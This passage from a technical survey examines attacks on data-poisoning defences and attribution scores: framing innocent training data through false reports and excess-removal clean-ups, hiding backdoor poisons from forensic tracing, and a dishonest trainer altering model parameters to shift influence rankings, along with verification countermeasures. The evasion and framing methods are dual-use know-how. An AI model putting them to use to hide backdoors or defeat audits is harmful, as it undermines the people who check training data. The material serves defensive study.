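The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data are a useful test of this definition. If a rule that deletes extreme scores removes their records, that is an ordinary false positive, because it would happen without an attacker. But if the defender deletes data only after somebody reports a suspicious prediction, a person could get the same four records deleted by falsely reporting the prediction for a child. That is clean-up framing, even though the scores are accurate and nobody has touched the training data. The deleted records look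 the same in both cases, so we can tell framing from error only by knowing what prompted the deletion.

The definition applies to data, but the wrong person can also be blamed when the data are harmful. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Poison Forensics* that training data often pass through several collectors, labellers and brokers. A broker may pass on a poison without knowing it.

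### Moving a stranger's score

Attackers who control only their own data can change other people's scores only by changing the model. When the loss is strongly convex, the theorem from Wang and colleagues limits that change to roughly a constant times the attacker's share of the data.

The one-parameter model with ten copies shows when this limit stops being reassuring. Suppose the attacker inserts $m$ copies with label 1, and $r$ honest examples have the same feature but the label 0. With the same ridge penalty of 1, the fitted parameter is $m/(m+r+1)$. Removing an honest example moves the parameter further than removing a copy does, by a factor of

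$$\frac{m}{r+1}$$

Ten copies made a lone honest example five times as influential as a copy, but with 1,000 honest examples that factor is only about 0.01. The attacker has to outnumber the honest examples that affect the same part of the model, and even a huge dataset may contain very few of them. Ten fake records of children could make each of four real ones look twice as influential as a fake. Rare data have high leverage and are the easiest to frame this way.

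These honest examples would still look innocent under a signed score. An attacker can raise an innocent example's signed score only by making it contribute to the wrong prediction. Poisons might do this in a deep network by changing the features it learns, so that the target resembles honest images from another class. Those images would then push the target towards the wrong label, which would frame them and hide the poisons.

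Hiding poisons also frames innocent examples, even if their scores stay the same, whenever the defender deletes a fixed number of examples. Suppose a defender always deletes the 100 highest-scoring examples, and 40 of them would normally be poisons. If the attacker hides 30 of those poisons, 30 innocent examples move into the top 100 and get deleted.

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid this by deleting examples whose scores lie far from the median, relative to a robust measure of spread. An attacker can't shift either statistic arbitrarily without controlling about half of the examples used to calculate it. However, they recommend calculating both from only the training examples with the predicted label, because this generally makes targets easier to find. An attacker who controls 1% of the dataset could then supply half of a class that makes up 2% of it. By adding many examples with scores near the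 median, the attacker could shrink the measured spread and make honest examples look anomalous.

### The excess-removal experiment

In a supplement to their paper, Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrate clean-up framing against their own defence. Their clean-up deletes examples until the prediction on the suspected target changes, and they ask what happens if that prediction was already correct.

They reused their car-and-dog backdoor, with 150 poisons among 10,000 training examples. The trigger was one brightened pixel, four brightened pixels or a fixed pattern of noise over the whole image. Normally, the attacker would put the trigger on a photograph of a car to get it classified as a dog. In the new version, the attacker leaves the training data alone and puts the trigger on a photograph of a dog. The model correctly classifies it as a dog, and the trigger increases its confidence.

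The poisons do support this prediction, and the scores mostly reflect that. With the noise trigger, GAS ranked the poisons with an AUPRC of 0.987 for photographs of dogs and 0.999 for cars. With the four-pixel trigger, the AUPRC was 0.937 for dogs and 0.984 for cars. The difference was large only with the one-pixel trigger, at 0.660 for dogs and 0.981 for cars. Because a few training examples have an unusually strong influence on the prediction for the photograph, the defender may mistake the photograph for the target of an attack and start the clean-up.

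The table shows what the clean-up deleted afterwards. Each cell gives the result for GAS, then for its layer-by-layer variant, GAS-L. Accuracy was about 99% before the clean-up.

| Trigger | Photograph | Poisons deleted | Clean data deleted | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | Car | 47.2% / 48.2% | 0% / 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Four pixels | Car | 67.6% / 69.1% | 0% / <0.01% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
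| Noise | Car | 67.9% / 69.4% | <0.01% / 0% | −0.1 / −0.1 |
| One pixel | Dog | 94.0% / 89.0% | 45.8% / 44.9% | −14.8 / −15.4 |
| Four pixels | Dog | 99.3% / 99.7% | 51.3% / 37.0% | −20.9 / −9.5 |
| Noise | Dog | 98.6% / 99.2% | 34.4% / 28.3% | −11.8 / −6.2 |

With photographs of dogs, the procedure deleted about 2,800 to 5,000 clean images, at least 18 for every poison, but it deleted almost none with photographs of cars.

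The difference comes from the stopping rule, which counts any change in the prediction as a success, even a change from right to wrong. Suppose the model answers "dog" when the sum of the training examples' contributions is positive. For a photograph of a car with the trigger, the clean images might contribute −4 and the poisons +10, for a total of 6. The answer changes once the poisons contribute less than 4, so the clean-up can stop after deleting just over 60% of them. For a photograph of a dog with the trigger, the clean images might contribute +4, for a total of 14. Deleting every poison still leaves 4, so the clean-up then has to delete clean images that support the answer "dog" until the model gets the photograph wrong.

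### How serious the attack is

The table covers only the cases in which the defender mistook the photograph of a dog for a target. This happened between 5% and 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker could keep trying with different photographs. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once after 14 attempts at a 5% success rate, or after four at 20%.

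The full clean-up had so many images to delete that it would have taken too long, so Hammoudeh and Lowd calculated the scores once and kept doubling the number of deletions until it was sufficient. They warn that this shortcut may understate the damage, because in the ordinary attack it deleted slightly less clean data than the full procedure did. But doubling can also delete too many images. If 2,600 deletions were enough, a search that jumped from 2,560 to 5,120 would delete almost twice as many as necessary, unless it then tried smaller numbers.

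The experiment covers one pair of classes and one small network, with at least ten trials for each setup. Hammoudeh and Lowd call it a proof of concept. The attacker wanted only to reduce the model's accuracy and didn't choose particular victims. Someone who wanted a rival's data deleted could try a photograph that resembles the rival's images, but the experiment doesn't show how precisely they could direct the deletions.

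### Limiting how much the defender deletes

Hammoudeh and Lowd's simplest suggested remedy is to have a person check the true label before the clean-up starts. That would stop this attack, because the photograph shows a dog, but somebody could still report a genuine mistake that no poison caused. For example, if the model is bad at recognising an unusual car, the clean-up would delete unpoisoned photographs of dogs until the model classified the car correctly.

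They also propose capping the clean-up, so that a person is brought in once it has deleted too many examples or raised the loss on held-out data too far. The defender could base the cap on the largest share of the data that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. In the car and dog experiment, a cap of 150 images would have let the clean-up stop the ordinary attack, which took about 70 to 105 deletions, and would have halted the excess removal before most of the damage.

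However, a cap on deletions that protects honest data can also protect poisons. An attacker who expects a limit of 150 deletions can insert 600 poisons, so the attack still works when the clean-up reaches the limit. The reviewer then has to decide whether the clean-up has stopped partway through a real attack or has started deleting innocent data. Looking at the most influential examples should help when the poisons carry a visible trigger, but less when they look like ordinary photographs with correct labels.

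After the ordinary attack, the clean-up left 46 to 79 of the 150 poisons in the training set, even without a cap. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, warn that undiscovered poisons can restore a backdoor even after the defender removes the known ones and retrains from scratch. A low cap makes this more likely.

The defender also has to decide whether the cap applies to each suspected target or to all of them together. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention both options. If each report can cause the deletion of up to 1.5% of the remaining data, 20 false reports could remove 26% of the dataset. A single cap for all reports prevents that, but an attacker could use it up with false reports, and the defender then couldn't respond automatically to a real attack.

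Their other suggestion is to delete only examples with sufficiently anomalous scores and then stop, even if the prediction hasn't changed. This deletes fewer ordinary photographs that only weakly support the prediction. But the clean-up is no longer guaranteed to defeat the attack on the target, and it doesn't protect rare examples such as the four children.

### Tracing an attack to its source

Poison forensics starts from a wrong prediction and tries to identify the data, and eventually the people, responsible for it. Precision, the share of blamed examples that really are poisons, is especially important here because falsely accusing someone can be worse than deleting benign data.

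Shan and colleagues found that influence functions had precision and recall below 69% against a backdoor on CIFAR-10. Their own method looks for groups of poisons instead. It describes each training example by a gradient that estimates the example's effect on the model, and sorts the examples into two clusters. It then fine-tunes the model to forget one cluster while remembering the rest of the data. If $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ is the model without the cluster, and $x_a$ is the input that the model wrongly labelled $y_a$, the method clears the cluster when

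$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \ge \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

Forgetting an innocent cluster should not make the model less confident in the attacker's label. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the average loss was 0.09 with all the data, 0.02 without an innocent cluster and 6.91 without a poisoned one. The method repeats the procedure on the remaining examples and treats any it can't rule out as poisoned.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, which had about 5,000 poisons, precision was 99.5%, so around 25 innocent images were still blamed each time.

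Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data and the tracing method. The attacker could make the poisons resemble clean data, split them into two clusters, or add "helper" images that fill the gap between the poisons and the clean data. The table shows results for a backdoor in face recognition (Trojan) and an attack on single CIFAR-10 images (Bullseye Polytope). It lists the strongest version of disguised poisons and helper images at which the attack still sometimes worked, and the version of split poisons with the lowest precision.

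| Attack | Countermeasure | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Trojan | Disguised poisons | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Trojan | Split poisons | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Trojan | 10,000 helper images | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | None | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Disguised poisons | 8.7% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
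| Bullseye Polytope | 10 helper images | 13.1% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

Combining two backdoors in one input didn't help the attacker either, and precision stayed above 95% when poisons made up half of the data. These results favour the defender against attempts to hide poisons, because the countermeasures that reduced precision most also ruined the attack.

The results are less reassuring about framing. In the Trojan attack, adding the helper images raised the share of blamed examples that were not poisons from 0.2% to 5.9%. A 21% success rate is poor for an attacker who needs a reliable backdoor, but a saboteur who only wants to start an investigation needs just one misclassification. However, some of the wrongly blamed images may be the attacker's own helper images, so it is unclear how many came from honest suppliers.

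### False reports

Forensic methods usually rely on the initial report being true. *Delta-Influence*, for example, can work from a single affected test input, so one false report could start a clean-up. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts a misclassified input that leads the investigation to an innocent supplier. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, and they leave it for future work.

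Their method has some protection against mistaken reports. If forgetting either cluster changes the wrong prediction, the method rules out poisoning and ends the investigation. In tests, it correctly ruled out poisoning for all 2,000 inputs that the researchers had altered to fool a finished model, and for 500 ordinary mistakes. This check might also stop the excess-removal attack, because the honest photographs of dogs and the poisons both support the prediction. But the tests did not include inputs designed to incriminate a particular supplier.

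So there is much less evidence for framing than for hiding. To test hiding, researchers have optimised poisons directly against GAS and TraceGuard and measured how much this weakened the attack. Of these studies, only the excess-removal experiment directly measures the deletion of large amounts of innocent data, and it covers a narrow setting. But the attacker in that experiment didn't have to weaken the backdoor or even change the poisons, so framing may be easier than hiding where the clean-up has no label check or cap.

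### Accusing suppliers

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) scores whole data suppliers instead of individual examples. It applies when several organisations train a model together while cryptography keeps their data private. After a wrong prediction, it calculates GAS scores for each organisation's data and averages the $k$ highest. This keeps a few poisons from being averaged away by thousands of clean examples. However, a few unusual but honest examples can also make their owner look responsible, and with $k=1$ a single example is enough.

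The threshold for an accusation was set to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary mistakes by clean models. That rate doesn't apply to mistakes that somebody has selected to cause a false accusation. An attacker who could collect 1,000 ordinary mistakes and predict their scores might expect to find about one that would cause one. The tests also gave every owner nearly the same mix of classes, so they provide little evidence about owners with unusual data, such as the only hospital in a group that treats children.

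Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report mistakes are honest, because a malicious reporter could incriminate a data owner. They suggest adding cryptographic commitments to address this. These could presumably prove that the model received a particular input and gave a particular answer. The photograph of a dog with a trigger would pass that test, so the defender would still need to check whether the answer was wrong and what caused it.

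In federated learning, attacks on contribution scores can already lower honest clients' shares, but a low share is not an accusation of poisoning. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present a method for identifying the clients behind an attack. They show theoretically that it can separate malicious from benign clients under a formal definition of poisoning, and they test it against adaptive attacks. This kind of guarantee may not cover a false report about a model that nobody has poisoned.

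Privacy protections make a false accusation harder to answer. UTrace reveals only one score for each owner, because scores for individual examples could leak information about the data. It also works from stored gradients, so owners can delete their records after training. An accused hospital might therefore be unable to identify the records that raised its score or produce them for inspection.

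## Changing the model or the test input instead of the data

Attribution scores depend on the model and the test input as well as the training data. Whoever trains the model or supplies the test input can therefore change how the training examples rank without altering any of them.

### Two parameters and two examples

Take a logistic regression with two parameters, $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$, that gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training example A has features $(10, 0)$, training example B has features $(0, 10)$ and the test input has features $(1, 1)$. All three have label 1. If the model gives label 1 probability $p$ on one of these examples, the gradient of the loss on that example is $-(1-p)x$. Suppose honest training ends at $(0.50, 0.45)$ and a dishonest trainer moves the parameters to $(0.45, 0.50)$.

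| | Honest parameters | Moved parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct label, A | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Probability of correct label, B | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Probability of correct label, test input | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Gradient dot product of A with test input | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Gradient dot product of B with test input | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The two training examples swap places, although no probability changes by more than half a percentage point. The model is confident about both, so a small absolute change in its error on either one is a large relative change, and the gradient changes in proportion.

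The cosine that GAS uses would not change here. In two-class logistic regression, each gradient is a multiple of the example's own features, so moving the parameters can change the gradient's length but not its direction. In a deep network, the direction also depends on the parameters, so moving them can change the cosine.

### A dishonest trainer

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, use the same weakness to attack data valuation. They described the experiments in a 2024 preprint, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. In their scenario, several vendors supply data to one party, which trains a model, computes influence scores on a test set, and gives a buyer the model and a ranking of the examples. This party secretly works with one vendor. It doesn't alter the data and it computes the scores correctly,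 but it trains the model dishonestly. Other vendors' examples then fall in the ranking, and the buyer overpays the colluding vendor.

Reporting false scores would be simpler, but the preprint argues that an auditor could detect this without seeing the training data. A correctly computed influence score is a linear function of the test gradient. If the model has $d$ parameters, the auditor can request scores for $d$ test inputs with linearly independent gradients, use them to predict the scores for any other input, and check the predictions on $d$ more. The largest model in the experiments has about 206,000 parameters, so the check would take more than 400,000 test inputs. It would also miss some simple falsifications, such as doubling one vendor's scores on every test input, because the scores would still be linear in the test gradient.

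To move a target example up the ranking, the trainer searches near the honest parameters $\theta^*$ for parameters $\theta'$ that solve

$$\min_{\lVert \theta' - \theta^* \rVert \le C}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S} I_{\theta'}(z) \;-\; I_{\theta'}(z_{\text{target}})$$

Here $I_{\theta'}(z)$ is the influence of example $z$ summed over the test set, $S$ contains every example that currently outranks the target, and the radius $C$ keeps the two models similar. Raising only the target's score worked less well, because other examples' scores can rise too. The search can get stuck, so the researchers ran it from five random starting points.

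### Differentiating through the inverse Hessian

Each step of the search needs the derivative of the scores with respect to the parameters, and every score contains an inverse Hessian. At any one step, the objective has the same gradient as a weighted sum of influence scores with fixed weights. That sum has the form $v_1^\top H^{-1} v_2$, where $v_1$ comes from the test gradients and $v_2$ from the weighted training gradients. The derivative of an inverse matrix is $\nabla(H^{-1}) = -H^{-1}(\nabla H)H^{-1}$, so

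$$\nabla\,(v_1^\top H^{-1} v_2) = (\nabla v_1)^\top u_2 + u_1^\top (\nabla v_2) - u_1^\top (\nabla H)\, u_2$$

with $u_1 = H^{-1}v_1$ and $u_2 = H^{-1}v_2$. The attacker approximates $u_1$ and $u_2$, holds them fixed and differentiates

$$v_1^\top u_2 + u_1^\top v_2 - u_1^\top H u_2$$

This expression has the right value and the right gradient but contains no inverse, and standard software can compute $Hu_2$ without storing $H$. For a model with 5,000 parameters, the trick reduced memory use from 8 GB to 1.7 GB. For the model with 206,000 parameters, it used 7 GB, whereas the direct method did not fit on a 12 GB graphics card.

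### How often the attack works

The researchers used a fixed ResNet-50 network to turn each image into 2,048 features and trained only a linear classifier on top. For each dataset they chose 50 training images at random and tried to move each one to the top of the ranking.

| Data | Honest accuracy | Success, losing at most 3 points of accuracy | Best success | Accuracy lost at best success (points) |
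|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 |

With 50 targets, the 85% cannot be exact. On the Pet and Caltech images, the success rates were the same when the target only had to reach the top 300, so attacks that got the target that high seem to have met the stricter criterion too.

As a baseline, the researchers trained the model with extra weight on the target. This never ranked a target first. It moved every Pet target into the top 300, but accuracy fell by 87.3 points. One likely reason is that a model trained heavily on an example fits it well, which shrinks the example's gradient.

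A loss of three points would raise the error rate on Caltech-101 from 5.1% to 8.1%, which is not negligible. But a buyer who never sees the honest model can't compare the manipulated one with it. Keeping the test set secret helps the buyer more, because the trainer then has to optimise against a different test set. Targets often lost their top place on an unknown test set, though they were more likely to stay in the top $k$ when $k$ was large.

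The researchers also tried to promote several targets at once. They define success as the fraction of targets that reach the top $k$ and report that this fraction falls as $k$ grows, which is impossible for a fixed ranking. They may instead have measured the share of the top $k$ places that the targets filled.

### Rankings that no parameters can produce

Even with a large radius, some targets never reached the top. For two-class logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$, the influence score, with positive values for helpful examples, is

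$$\frac{1}{n}\; y_t\, y\; \sigma(-y_t\theta^\top x_t)\; \sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\; x_t^\top H^{-1} x$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ belong to the test input. Both $\sigma$ factors are positive whatever the parameters are, so a trainer can change a score's sign only by changing the Hessian.

Sometimes that isn't possible either. Let $e_1$ be the vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and suppose the test input is $e_1$ with label 1. The training set contains $e_1$ and $-e_1$, both with label 1, and every other training example has features at right angles to $e_1$. For any parameters, $e_1$ has a positive score, $-e_1$ has a negative one and the rest score zero. So $-e_1$ can never rank first, and if the training set contains $k$ copies of $e_1$, $-e_1$ can never enter the top $k$. The theorem doesn't establish how common such examples are in real data. In the experiments, the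 hardest examples to move were those in the middle of the original ranking, whose scores were less sensitive to the parameters.

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* uses the opposite sign convention and proves the theorem with the two examples' roles reversed. Taken literally, this convention values most highly the examples that most increase the test loss, which no buyer would want. The attack should work in either direction, because examples at both ends of the original ranking were easy to move. If the scores are used to find poisons instead of to set payments, the same search could hide a poison or make a benign example look like one.

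### Scaling the parameters

The researchers' second attack needs no search. It targets a method for making classifiers fairer. The method uses influence scores from a base model to weight each training example, then trains a new model on the weighted data. The attacker multiplies all the base model's parameters by a positive constant. In a two-class linear model, this doesn't change any predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same.

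The scores do change, because scaling affects the model's errors unevenly. Suppose $y\,\theta^\top x$ is 1 for one training example and 3 for another. The model's errors on them are 26.9% and 4.7%, a ratio of about 6. If the attacker doubles the parameters, the errors become 11.9% and 0.25%, a ratio of about 48.

The researchers tested the attack on data about income, credit risk and rearrest, and measured how much the rate of positive predictions differed between two groups, such as men and women. The attack widened this gap by up to 16% (apparently percentage points) compared with the fairer model that the method would otherwise have produced, while accuracy stayed similar. The effect did not grow steadily with the constant, but an attacker needs only one constant that works. An auditor who checked the base model's probabilities as well as its labels might notice that the model had become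 overconfident.

All these results are for logistic regression, with fixed features in the image experiments. Reordering the scores might be easier in a deep network, which has more parameters to adjust and whose gradients can also change direction. But the search would have to differentiate through a much larger Hessian, and influence functions are less accurate for deep networks. Yadav and colleagues leave large models to future work.

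### Changing the test input

Altering the test input is an older idea. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) mainly studied methods that highlight the important parts of an image, but they also attacked influence functions. They retrained the last layer of Inception v3, an image network, on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers, and the network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images.

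With the model fixed, the attack can work only through the test gradient. It takes the three most influential training images, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and changes each pixel of the test image $x$ by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers their combined score:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{3} \text{score}(z_i, x)\Bigr)$$

The attacker needs the model and the training gradients to compute this perturbation. On 200 test images with $\varepsilon = 8$ (presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255), an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. The scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random perturbations of about the same size still left a rank correlation of 0.8, so most of the effect came from the perturbation's direction.

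In one case, the training images rated most influential for a picture of a sunflower showed sunflowers and yellow petals before the attack. Afterwards they showed pink and red roses, although the model had become more confident that the picture was of a sunflower. The directions that change the scores most can differ from those that change the prediction most, so an attacker can change the scores while barely affecting the prediction.

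Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the interpretation method correctly describes the model's behaviour at the altered input, so results like these don't mean the method is broken. The network is very sensitive to the change in the input. But an investigator who wants to know why the model recognises such flowers would still be misled.

The experiment suggests a risk to poison detection, but it involved no poisons. To hide poisons from an investigator, an attacker would have to alter the input so that their scores fell but the model still misbehaved. The researchers also trained only the last layer of a two-class model, and replications seem to be scarce. A defender could add a little random noise to a suspicious input and recompute the scores. A complete change in the ranking would be a warning sign, but the test could miss an input optimised to survive noise. Data payments are less exposed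 to this attack, because buyers usually average scores over many test inputs that sellers don't choose.

### Retraining the model

A buyer who suspects the trainer can train the model again. This is easiest in the very setting where Yadav and colleagues demonstrated their attack, because fitting a linear classifier to fixed features takes little computing power. If the loss has a curvature of at least $m$ in every direction, the auditor can even skip the retraining, because the gradient of the training loss at the delivered parameters limits how far the trainer can have moved them:

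$$\lVert\theta' - \theta^*\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\nabla L(\theta')\rVert}{m}$$

One pass over the training data is enough to calculate the gradient. Yadav and colleagues suggest similarly checking that the model is at least at a local minimum.

The bound requires something like a penalty on large parameters. Without one, the loss may have no minimum, since a linear model with 2,048 features can probably classify all 3,680 Pet images perfectly, and scaling up its parameters would then keep lowering the loss. An honest trainer would have to stop before reaching a minimum and would also fail a strict check. The check is less informative for deep networks, which have many minima and rarely reach one exactly.

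A new random seed changes a deep network's parameters even without tampering, so an auditor has to compare scores across several runs. Suppose the auditor trains 19 more models by the same recipe. If the delivered model was trained honestly, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a given vendor's total score is higher in it than in any of the other 19. The auditor has to choose the vendor before seeing the scores, because some candidates will stand out by chance. Among 50,000 individual examples, for instance, about 2,500 would have their highest score in the delivered model.

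### Verifying the training run

An auditor who copies the seed and the order of the data may not get exactly the same parameters if the hardware differs. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that three types of graphics processor gave different results with the same seed and data order. Processors add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

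Their solution is to compute in higher precision and round after each intermediate step. Two processors can still round a value in opposite directions if it lies near a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded such values and the auditor rounds them the same way. Both sides store cryptographic hashes of their checkpoints in a tree with a single hash at the top. If the top hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint at which the runs diverged, and a judge needs to repeat only that part of training.

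The method reproduced training exactly for networks with 23 million and 117 million parameters. It should expose a trainer who changes the parameters after training, even slightly, but the auditor has to repeat the whole training run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look for checks that need less compute. The trainer gives the auditor the data, the code and regular checkpoints, and the auditor retrains only selected segments. A memorisation test covers the rest. A model usually fits the data it has just seen better than held-out data, so each checkpoint should show a jump in fit on the preceding segment's data. The new tests would take about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting any retraining. But Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect attacks that make small changes to the parameters, as the valuation attack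 does. Retraining the last segment would catch such a change only if the change exceeded the tolerance for hardware noise.

This work builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which uses checkpoints to show that somebody did the computation needed to train a model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found ways to fake such proofs with little computation, and concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

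Cryptography offers stronger guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor that the trainer followed a stated procedure on a fixed dataset without revealing the data or the parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) considers proofs of training practical for simple models such as logistic regression. Proofs of training are slow for deep networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes per training iteration on VGG-11, an older image network, so 10,000 iterations would take about 104 days.

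Fine-tuning takes less computation to verify if the trainer updates only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for its smaller add-on, or roughly two days for 10,000 steps. Liang and colleagues skip the proofs of individual steps and prove only the finished model's loss on text that the auditor chooses after the trainer commits to the parameters. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the operations they measured took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. However, a manipulated model that performs almost as well as an honestly trained one could pass this check.

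None of these checks stops a trainer from training honestly many times and delivering the model that most favours one vendor. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data and a number that the trainer picks, so that trainers can try different seeds. Letting the auditor pick the number after the trainer has fixed the data and settings would prevent this. Comparing the model with 19 further runs helps less, because if the trainer chose the best of 20 honest runs, the vendor's total would be higher than in all 19 new runs only about half the time.

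### Verifying the scores

An auditor can also check the scores instead of the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its data and parameters, proves that training on the data produced the parameters, and later answers an auditor's questions with further proofs. In principle, the auditor could ask for an example's attribution score.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) uses retraining instead of cryptographic proofs. It defines good scores as those that best predict how models trained on random subsets of the data will behave. Tampering with the final model can't affect these scores, because they describe the training procedure, but for the same reason they may not explain a particular delivered model.

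A dishonest buyer could halve every score to save money, and an auditor who only checked how well the scores predict would not know whether better predictions were possible. Karchmer and colleagues therefore test whether the prediction error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any linear scores could achieve. The auditor has to train on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ models, regardless of the dataset's size.

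A lot of cheating can still fit within the tolerance. If each example has an even chance of being in a subset, changing the best scores by a vector $\Delta$ raises the mean squared error by $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. Suppose 50,000 examples have scores of equal size and together explain a variance of 1. Doubling the scores of a seller with 1% of the data raises the error by only 0.01, so detecting it would take on the order of 10,000 retrainings, ignoring constants. Doubling the score of a single example raises the error by 0.00002, which would take on the order of 2.5 billion retrainings to detect.
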